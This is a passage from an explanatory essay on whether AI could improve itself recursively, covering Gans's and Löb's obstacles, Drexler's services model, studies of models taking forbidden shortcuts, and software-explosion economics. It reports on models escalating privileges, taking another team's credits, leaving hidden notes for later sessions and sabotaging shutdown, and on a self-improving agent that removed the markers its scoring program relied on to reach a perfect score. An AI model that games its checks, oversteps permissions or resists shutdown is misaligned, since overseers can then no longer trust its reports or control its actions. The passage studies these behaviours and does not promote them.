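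$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds-c(y)$$

as large as possible. The first term is what it can take, and the second is what it has to spend. Suppose people at every level of strength hold the same amount, so that $f(s)=1$. If the cost is $y^2/4$, each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, and the AI continues until it can take everything. If the cost is $y^2$, it stops at a strength of one half.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would soon be stronger than the AI that switched it on. It would take that AI's resources and use them to gain still more power instead of making paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on.

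The paperclip AI might try to give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it collects. But the specialist would have to decide when its job was done. Since it might be needed again and could not switch itself back on, it would have a reason to keep gathering power. This is the paperclip-counting problem again, with the paperclip AI in the position of the worried human.

The AI in Gans's model gives up only the ability to seize resources. It still switches on research specialists, because they have no power to take anything from it, so its methods keep improving. The result no longer holds if an AI can improve while committing itself to its original goals. Gans calls such an AI integrated and leaves open whether one is possible. Salib considers the assumption about specialists highly debatable, and his own argument does not rely on it.

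### Why a successor's safety is hard to prove

An AI could avoid the gamble if it could prove in advance that its successor would be safe. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this, known as the Löbian obstacle after the logician Martin Löb. It arises as follows:

1. An agent acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe.
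2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms, but finds proofs faster.
3. It can't check all the successor's actions beforehand. If it could work them out itself, it would not need a smarter successor.
4. It therefore needs a general argument. The successor will do only what it has proved safe, and whatever these axioms prove is true, so everything the successor does will be safe.
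5. The agent cannot prove that whatever these axioms prove is true, because they are its own axioms as well.

The false statement 1 = 2 illustrates why the last step holds. Because 1 = 2 is false, the claim "if my axioms prove that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2" amounts to saying that the axioms never prove it, which means they are consistent, or free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

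Löb's theorem extends the result to every statement. Write $T$ for the system of axioms, $T\vdash\varphi$ for "$T$ proves the statement $\varphi$", and $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. Then

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

A system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only about statements it can already prove. Suppose the successor might later prove that opening valve 7 is safe. The first agent cannot rely on that future proof unless it can already prove this itself, which would make the successor's proof unnecessary.

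An agent can trust a successor whose axioms are weaker than its own, but that successor can only trust one whose axioms are weaker still. If the first agent's axioms are five levels above the basic ones, the chain of trust ends after five generations, and each generation can prove less mathematics than the last.

Logicians have found technical ways around this. One uses a number $k$ whose value the agents never learn. An agent may trust its successor's proofs as long as $k$ is above zero, and $k$ falls by one with each generation. From outside the system, $k$ can be as large as we like, but it is unclear what $k$ would mean to a real agent.

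The problem remains open. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes an assumption in a theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport about when an agent would keep its own way of making decisions. The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly which action its later self will judge best. A small error in that knowledge weakens the guarantee by the same amount, so the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns. According to his MATS profile, Demski is now modelling when one reasoner should trust another, where one represents human scientific progress and the other represents progress in AI.

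The obstacle rules out a certain kind of proof, but an agent could improve itself without one. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites its code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) note in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical self-improving systems have given up this standard. These systems instead try a change and measure the result.

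Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score does not match its potential for further self-improvement. An AI that always kept its highest-scoring version might therefore discard the one that would have led to better successors. A coding score is even weaker evidence of whether the AI's goal has changed. An AI might never upgrade if it required proof that its goal would stay the same, but it could go ahead if it accepted a 90 per cent chance.

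### Safer upgrades, and rivals

Some upgrades pose less risk to an AI's goal than others. If an AI rewrites the routine that searches its files, it can run the old and new versions side by side and keep the old one as a backup. A newly trained agent is much harder to check, because training may have changed everything at once.

This reply works best for the ordinary code around a neural network. The network itself has no separate part that holds the goal, so an AI cannot simply leave the goal untouched during retraining. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, raises the possibility that an AI might design a more comprehensible kind of AI that can understand itself, and concludes, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

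Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively low-risk upgrade, but says an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which would give people a chance to notice and intervene. Renting existing computers would not require a factory, though. He also thinks a large gain in speed could change an AI's priorities, just as a human mind running thousands of times faster would find the ordinary world frustratingly slow. This seems a much weaker worry than the one about retraining. He is not convinced that making exact copies is safe for an AI either, because their goals could differ from the original's. If the original's goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy's goal is to bend the metal itself.

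The risk from new data depends on how the AI uses it. A driverless taxi that looks up today's road closures improves its world model without changing its network. Retraining the network on a year of road closures could also change its goals. Salib's argument therefore applies most strongly to retraining and new agents, and leaves an AI considerable room to improve through computers, tools and stored knowledge.

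Rivalry could also make a risky upgrade worthwhile. Suppose that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of losing its place to a rival if it doesn't upgrade, and that upgrading would remove the threat. The 1.5-fold upgrade is then worth accepting if the goal has more than a 33 per cent chance of surviving, down from 67 per cent without the rival. Salib thinks AIs might escape such a race more easily than people, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to inspect one another's code. But he expects people to keep building new models, and companies tend to stop running the old ones.

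### Improvement as a service

Drexler questions whether the AI that does the improving needs to be an agent of this kind. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each perform particular tasks, and some of them develop new services. Together these systems can supply agents as one of their products, but agents do not drive their progress.

Language translation is one of Drexler's examples of a service. To improve it, a company might use one system to collect text, a second to propose training methods and a third to test the results. None of them modifies itself or needs any goal beyond its task. The company can still create a recursive loop by using better coding tools to build better testing tools, and using those to build better coding tools. Drexler expects automated research to speed up AI progress, and argues that people could guide and monitor the research from outside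 its central process without slowing it down.

If he is right, the loop no longer depends on whether an AI wants to improve itself or can trust a successor. Gans's obstacle also disappears, because the company decides which specialists to switch on. But limiting each task does not limit the total work, because the company assigns another task when a system completes one and stops.

Drexler acknowledges that his model still brings "ample risks", because advanced services could help bad actors, support disruptive or addictive products, and make dangerous agents easier to build. He adds that the conditions that would prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in such systems need further study.

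The strongest evidence against the model as a forecast is that developers are building agents. Drexler argued that highly general agents would offer no compelling value over services, but Zhang and colleagues report that major laboratories are investing heavily in agents that refine their own prompts, tools, memory and even parameters. Developers evidently see value in agents, though services might still be enough for rapid progress.

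### When people direct the work

A company can also continue the loop whatever its AI prefers, as long as the AI does the research it is assigned. Salib allows for this, since his predicted plateau depends on AIs having some say, and he warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves.

The AI's motive therefore matters less for the speed of the loop, but it still matters for the risk. Imagine two companies whose models improve at the same rate, so that the same growth formula describes both. The first company's models aim only to finish assigned tasks, while the second's have picked up an open-ended goal that nobody intended. Each improvement would give the second company's models more ways to pursue that goal, and Bostrom's reasons for seeking resources would apply to them. Whenever the company retrains its models, it also faces the problem that Salib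 describes for an AI, since the new model may learn a different goal from the old one.

### What language models do in tests

Researchers have begun to test whether current language models pursue sub-goals of this kind without being told to. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model must submit a training job to a cluster of AI chips before a deadline, and can jump the queue by using an account with higher privileges. In a second, it can cover a cloud-computing shortfall by taking another team's credits. In a third, it can leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

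Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The table shows the rate for six of the conditions, with 210 runs in each.

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with the stakes described as critical | 1.9% |
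| Rules about the shortcut left vague | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The difference between 8.1 and 0.5 per cent suggests that usefulness matters, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect. But when the official route was open, the models nearly always used it and stopped when the task was complete. Most of those that took a shortcut had tried the official route first. This looks more like the pursuit of a bounded goal than an open-ended search for resources.

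The rates also varied widely between models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17 per cent of runs and together accounted for two-thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks, including the one with the cloud credits, produced most of the cases. The other four, including those with the chip cluster and the hidden notes, together produced only 13 cases in 960 runs.

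Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested seven models in a more open setting. Each model managed a Linux computer through a series of ten tasks, and another language model looked for signs that it had gathered resources or powers it did not need. This second model flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent. On resource acquisition alone, GPT-5 mini scored 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no other model scored above 0.008.

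Even these low figures may include ordinary mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, partly because it tended to finish one task and start the next without waiting for instructions, inventing requirements as it went. The figures could also be too low, because human reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge had passed, so the correction assumes that the judge missed nothing.

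Prompts can greatly change the results. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire more privileges and expand its role, the judge flagged all 40 runs. In a follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown, and a follow-up analysis that found ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to the prompt could explain much of that behaviour.

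A prompt can also supply the open-ended goal that the theory requires. One scenario in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) puts a model in charge of organising a climate conference and makes "maximum positive impact on climate action" its primary goal. A model that gathered extra resources might be following the prompt, so its behaviour would be weak evidence of goals acquired in training.

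Neither *Instrumental Choices* nor *SysAdmin* measured whether a model would choose to change its own weights or learning algorithm. Some coding agents rewrite their own code, but their designers built them to do it. Both papers' tests were also short, and *SysAdmin* allowed at most 25 turns per task. An agent with so little time would have almost no reason to improve itself first, even if Omohundro's argument were correct.

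## The view that software improvement alone can run away

A company could improve its AI without more chips, because better software gets more out of the same machines. Some writers argue that once AI does the research, this progress could speed itself up without any new hardware. The argument was originally about a single AI rewriting its own code, but the modern version is about a company whose AI systems have taken over its researchers' work.

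### Returns on reinvested thought

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast Good's argument as a question about investment. An AI can use its thinking to make its mind larger, faster or better designed, and the improved mind then does more thinking. Yudkowsky called this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment.

He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if $k$ is above one and dies away if it is below one. Fermi let $k$ rise to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If the other neutrons, which come out at once, had given the same $k$ on their own, the level would have doubled every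 tenth of a second.

The reactor shows that the delay before each return matters as well as the return's size, though Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent. He compared an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. The second grows about 6,300-fold in a year if the investor keeps reinvesting. He therefore expected a self-improving AI to rewrite its code or rent computers long before it built a chip factory.

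Yudkowsky had no self-improving AI to measure in 2013, so he looked for evidence in human evolution. By the dates he used, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had required ten times as much evolution as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

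The growth of our ancestors' brains also supports this view. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth that energy, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, because a smaller brain could have done the same thinking.

Evolution achieved this although it is slow and cannot plan ahead. A mutation that gives a 3 per cent advantage has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of 500,000 it takes about 875 generations to do so. Engineers can plan several changes together, so Yudkowsky thought they should be able to make the same progress more easily.

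His last step was to "fold in" the curve. Natural selection pushed on the brain from outside, with what he took to be fairly steady force. In a self-improving AI, the strength of the push would depend on how capable the AI already was. If a steady push brings steady gains, a growing push should bring faster and faster ones. He predicted that an AI left to itself would either get stuck early or start growing very rapidly, with only a narrow range of cases in between.

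One weakness is that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answered that a mutation with a tiny advantage hardly ever spreads, so the benefit of each improvement cannot have fallen very far. He admitted an exception if people strongly preferred clever mates, since a small gain in intelligence could then have led to many more offspring.

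The fossils do seem to be evidence against the idea that every small gain in intelligence needs exponentially more effort. They are much weaker evidence about whether $k$ is above one for AI research, because that depends on how much faster a slightly better AI researcher finds the next improvement, which we can't learn from fossils.

### More researchers on the same chips

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the modern case for this view in March 2025, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They relied on data about how research effort has improved software.

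If AI does the research, a company can double its number of researchers without hiring people or buying chips, by improving the software so that each AI researcher needs half as much compute. Other software improvements make each AI researcher smarter or faster. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) puts all these improvements on one scale by counting software as having doubled when it boosts research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would.

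A standard equation from the economics of innovation describes what happens next. Let $A$ be the level of software and $R$ the amount of research effort. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units of time,

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually below one because they duplicate one another's ideas and wait for one another's results. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5, each time software becomes twice as good, the same team's percentage rate of improvement falls to 71 per cent of its previous value.

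The ratio of the two is the returns to software research, $r=\lambda/\beta$. Dividing the equation by $A$ gives the growth rate, $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. When software doubles, the second factor shrinks by $2^{\beta}$. To keep the growth rate where it was, research effort must therefore rise by a factor of

$$2^{\beta/\lambda}=2^{1/r}.$$

With $\lambda=0.6$ and $\beta=0.5$, $r$ is 1.2, and the company needs about 1.78 times as many researchers after each software doubling to keep up the pace. The doubling gives it twice as many, so progress speeds up. If $\lambda$ is 0.4 instead, $r$ is 0.8 and the company needs about 2.38 times as many researchers. It still gets only twice as many, so progress slows down. The threshold between speeding up and slowing down is $r=1$.

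$R$ now rises in step with $A$, so we can replace $R$ with $A$, and the growth rate becomes $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before, a factor of about 0.93 in the first case and 1.07 in the second. (In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, the elasticity of yearly improvement is $1+\lambda-\beta$, or 1.1 and 0.9.) The table shows how long the same gains take in each case if the first doubling takes one month.

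| Improvement in software | Months if $r$ is 1.2 | Months if $r$ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 11.2 | 41.8 |
| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 13.1 | 97.5 |
| Without limit | 14.9 | never reached |

The difference is small at first. After one doubling, a factor of 0.93 would be hard to distinguish from one of 1.07. Even with $r$ at 0.8, software becomes a thousand times better in little more than a year, so an $r$ below one would not by itself mean slow AI progress.

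In the first column, infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 months, much as they fit into four years in Chalmers's speed explosion. But by the hundredth doubling, the software would be about $10^{30}$ times as good as at the start, and the AI researchers would have to invent, test and install the next doubling in about 46 minutes. The equation leaves out the time experiments take and any limit on what software can do. Davidson and Houlden point out that no program will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top human expert. We can still conclude from the model that progress would speed up for as long as $r$ stayed above one.

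### What the data say about r

The same equation gives a way to estimate $r$ from history. If software has been improving at a steady rate, $r$ equals the number of times software doubled for each doubling of research effort. If effort doubled five times while software doubled six times, $r$ was 1.2.

The best data come from computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports a study of Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. Epoch's researchers measured improvement by the extra computing time that would have given the same gain, and effort by the number of tests that developers ran. They estimated $r$ at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. A runaway requires $r$ above 1, which is only a little more than one standard error higher, so the data suggest that chess software would not run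 away but do not rule it out.

Epoch AI also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The middle estimate was above one in all four, but none was clearly above one statistically. Each estimate also compares a single average growth rate with a count of the people who published papers in the field. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result. It cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, so software research seems to have unusually high returns.

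Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for image recognition, about 1.4, and adjust it for a scenario in which AI does all the research and the company gets no new chips.

| Adjustment | Estimate of $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: compute needed to train image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows smarter models, which do better research | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
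| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger machines that make new ideas workable | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

They treat anything from 0.4 to 3.6 as possible and give $r$ about a 60 per cent chance of being above one. The final figure depends heavily on judgement. For example, Davidson and Houlden double the estimate in the second row, choosing a factor between about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other adjustments in proportion, $r$ would have been 1.02, just above the threshold. With 2.5, it would have been 1.5.

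In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI later estimated $r$ for language models. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, $r$ was above one. When they used OpenAI's staff and spending on compute instead, their figures implied an $r$ of about 0.96. They also argue that all their estimates should fall by about two-thirds if compute for experiments stopped growing, which would put them all below one. Davidson and Houlden reduced their own estimate by only a quarter to account for the same problem.

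Neither measure of effort is very good, because both leave out relevant research. Language models use "residual connections", which pass information around layers of a network and owe much to work on image recognition. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, and OpenAI's payroll leaves out the university research its staff learned from. Ho and Whitfill think that counting this outside research could raise the estimate of $r$, because it has probably grown more slowly than research inside the companies.

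They have a deeper worry about the equation itself, which economists designed for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Here it has to describe a workforce that might grow a thousandfold. It also treats a cleverer researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although nobody knows the number. They recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. That seems more useful than adjusting the old data again.

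### How fast and how far

Even if $r$ is above one, progress might accelerate only slightly before software approached its limits. Davidson and Houlden ran simulations to estimate how much it could accelerate. The simulations begin when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the stock of chips stays the same and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

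The immediate speed-up from having 900 times as much research labour would be much less than 900-fold, because researchers get in one another's way and share the same chips. In Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model, the extra copies multiply the speed of software progress by 2.8 and faster thinking by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Five AI researchers gave survey answers that imply a factor of about 10, or 28 when they considered each source of speed separately. The simulations use values from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Davidson and Houlden kept the figure low partly because earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

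The second is how much better software can get. They suppose that training the first such AI takes about $10^{28}$ calculations, and that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ in its first thirty years. This suggests training could become roughly ten thousand times as efficient before it matched human learning. Efficiency might then improve further, since an AI could learn from thousands of years' worth of experience, use better teaching material and share what it knows directly with its copies. They allow for a total improvement of six to sixteen factors of ten, and assume that $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

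This is the most speculative number in the model. The efficiency of reaching GPT-2's level has improved 700-fold since 2019, which is just under three factors of ten. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a co-author accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than in the simulations, which would make very dramatic outcomes more likely.

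In the simulation results below, a "year of progress" means a year of recent AI progress from better software and more compute together. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
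|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The more likely outcome would still be a very large change, since AI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years. But the feedback loop contributes less to it than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests. An initial jump of more than sixfold would deliver three years of progress in one year even if the pace then held steady, and about 60 per cent of the jumps drawn in the simulations are that large.

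The median case shows this more clearly. Software at first doubles about every 11 days, compared with every three months before. With $r$ starting at 1.2 and the limit 11 years of progress away, $r$ drops below one after seven or eight doublings. The pace has risen by about 17 per cent by then, but it later falls, and the year ends with about 26 doublings, or a little over three years of overall progress. At the initial pace, there would have been 32 doublings.

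So with the median values, the loop mostly prolongs a sudden burst of progress. It becomes the main cause of rapid progress, and produces ten years of progress in one, only in the less likely cases where $r$ starts well above one and software is far from its limits. When Davidson and Houlden instead let AI take over the research gradually, starting when software was further from its limits, the chance of ten years' progress in one rose to 32 per cent.

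### The time it takes to train a new model

The argument so far assumes that a better algorithm immediately improves the company's AI researchers. But many improvements help only after the company trains a new model, and training a leading model takes about three months. This delay might seem to limit progress to one step every three months.

The research organisation Forethought examines this objection in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and replies that better software can also shorten training. If an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model, the company can train a more capable model in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. To keep accelerating, it has to use some of its improvements to shorten training.

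Suppose software must double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The company then needs a sixth doubling to halve the training time, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In the worked example where $r$ is 1.2, the pace doubles after every ten doublings of software. Retraining raises that to eleven, and the endless series of doublings takes about 16.4 months instead of 14.9.

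Retraining slows progress more when acceleration is fast. If software would otherwise have to double only once for the pace of progress to double, with retraining it has to double twice. The reply also depends on spreading a training run over more chips at once. A run is harder to shorten if some of its steps have to happen in order.

The timing also depends on how long training runs take at the start. The calculation above assumes that they have been getting shorter for some time as AI gradually speeds up research. Forethought also modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over the research while a training run still takes 100 days. In one version, software reaches infinity after about five months without retraining and about 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days, the 16 months falls to about ten. A software explosion that finishes in less than ten months therefore looks unlikely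 if training still takes three months when it begins.

Retraining therefore seems a good objection to scenarios in which AI becomes vastly more capable over a weekend, but a much weaker one to the claim that progress could accelerate over a year or two. Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their simulations and found that the results hardly changed.

### Programs that rewrite programs

Some improvements need no retraining. A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it that controls what the model reads, which tools it can use and how it checks its work. Engineers can change that program in minutes, and since 2025 several systems have made such changes by themselves.

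Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, uses Gemini language models to improve programs. Engineers supply a program and a way to score it. The models suggest edits, the system runs each edited version, and the best versions become the starting points for more edits. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It also made a key calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the whole training by 1 per cent.

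That last result creates a feedback loop, because Gemini also suggests the edits, but the loop is very weak. Google would need about 69 successive gains of that size to halve the training time, and a shorter training run does not make AlphaEvolve better at finding the next gain unless Google uses the savings to build a better model.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in the same month, a coding agent edits its own program. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one and prompts it to improve its code using records of tasks it failed. It then tests the new version on programming problems. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Its changes included better tools for editing files and a step that compares several attempted solutions.

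The researchers also tested whether one gain made the next one easier. In a comparison run, the original agent wrote all the edits, so improvements in coding could not lead to better edits. That run made less progress, which is direct evidence of recursive improvement in Yampolskiy's sense, on a small scale. But the language model inside the agent never changed, and better tools can probably improve the same model's performance only up to a limit.

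A version's own score is a poor guide to how well its successors will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built later in 2025, therefore also uses the scores of each version's descendants to choose which version to develop further.

None of these experiments gives a value for $r$, but they show how much a self-improving system depends on its scoring method. One test of the Darwin Gödel Machine was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect these claims. In work published up to 2026, self-improvement has generally been strongest where a proof checker or tests can judge the result, and weakest where a model judges its own answers.

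An AI research company needs good judgement about which questions to study, as well as repaired software, and there may be no automatic test for that judgement. Much of today's training also relies on human examples, which will be less useful once AI is better than the people who wrote them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this would slow the loop, but argues that reinforcement learning can already produce better-than-human data. That argument is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check each attempt quickly. It leaves open how an AI would score a research plan whose value might not become clear for months.

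## The view that returns fall too fast for a runaway

Most sceptics accept that AI can help improve AI, but they doubt that the gains would be large enough to keep the process accelerating, or that one system could keep them to itself for long.

### Hanson's case against a lone runaway

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could do this largely on its own, perhaps within weeks or over a couple of years. The economist Robin Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps its main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when it can take over most industries.

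Hanson thought one real team had come close to trying this. The engineer Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his group publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving them. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the group much, because a useful tool also depends on "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

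Hanson expected the same of AI. If AI systems get better mainly by accumulating knowledge and small features, and developers share standards and trade with one another, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any project leaving the others behind. To break away, a project would need a rapid series of deep insights into the basic design of AI, and Hanson had seen no sign of one in AI research. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, and he considered even that far too little to take over the world.

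In a later post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson asked why feedback should work so much better inside one project than outside it, when the rest of the world is already trying to improve software and can use most of the same methods. A secretive project stops its rivals from copying its discoveries, but it also gives up the money it could earn by selling them. Hanson compared someone who expects one project to outpace the world with someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and imagines a single blacksmith creating it.

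Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had done too little to improve the making of tools. He claimed only that returns had not fallen much on the way to human intelligence, not that they never fall. He also expected plenty of room for improvement just above that level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. He guessed that scientists would think at least a thousand times more productively if they wasted no effort on red herrings and silly ideas. Hanson answered that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. That seems fair, because a list of flaws shows that improvement is possible but not how much work each correction would take.

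Language models have since provided some evidence for each of their views. A single training run can make one network better at translation, programming and law, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of a mind assembled from thousands of separate modules. But discoveries have spread much as he expected. In 2024, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model led to Muon, a training method that cut the time by 21 per cent. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, name three much larger models that other developers have trained with it.

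Hanson took seriously the possibility that the world economy would start growing hundreds of times faster within a century, but his main conclusion was that one small project could not plausibly achieve such growth alone. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he gave such a scenario a probability of much less than one per cent, partly because it needs an advance that is sudden, broadly useful and kept secret for a long time. His argument does not rule out a fast loop that runs through several competing companies at once.

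Hanson also had a doubt about the loop itself. Many things in an economy speed one another up, yet the total usually grows only exponentially. A writer who picks two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can easily get a curve that goes to infinity. Hanson wrote that an explosion would require the loop to be much stronger than the effects that work against it.

### Ideas that get harder to find

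Computer chips are the best-known example of falling returns to research. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. The industry kept up this pace only by adding researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, reports that keeping it up had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

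The same figures can also be used to argue against this view. Over roughly forty years, chips went through about 20 doublings while research effort doubled only a little over four times. The chip equivalent of $r$, the returns to software research, is therefore almost 5. Each doubling took only about 16 per cent more researchers than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply. It didn't because denser chips do not add chip researchers, whereas more efficient software does add researchers in a company where AI does the research.

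So $r$ already includes falling returns. A sceptic can argue that $r$ is too low, and some estimates of it for software are below one, but falling returns are not a separate reason to expect the loop to fail.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case against the claim that recursive self-improvement will make the general intelligence of artificial agents grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. He argues that such an unusual claim needs strong evidence, and gives several reasons for doubt besides the difficulty of finding ideas. One slow step can hold up the whole process, physical limits can intervene, and large improvements in computers may bring only small improvements in intelligence. These are good reasons not to assume Good's missing premise, but Thorstad does not measure the strength of the loop,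 which could still be enough to accelerate growth for a while.

A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, shows how much the last of Thorstad's reasons could matter. Suppose that designing machines is like chess, where each step up in strength takes far more computing than the last. If a machine's yearly improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then raising its intelligence from 10 to 1,000 only triples the yearly gain. The percentage growth rate falls to about a thirtieth of what it was, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly. The post calls such diminishing returns very plausible for machine design, but says no one can know for sure.

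In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam applies the argument to current AI. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. No company can triple its staff every year for long. When hiring slows, AI has to make up for the lost growth in research effort before it can speed up progress. A company could therefore hand over much of its research to AI and still progress at the same rate.

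A runaway is still possible when needs rise exponentially, because the loop's output also rises exponentially. If $r$ is above one, each doubling of software supplies more than enough AI researchers to complete the next doubling in the same time. Naam's argument therefore depends on his estimate that the present loop is several times too weak to sustain itself.

### A robot that picks only the low apples

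Cunningham and Shetty explain falling returns by distinguishing between AI and human researchers. Their model represents possible improvements to a piece of software as apples on a tree. An AI agent is a robot that picks quickly and cheaply but cannot reach the top, while people are slower but can reach every apple.

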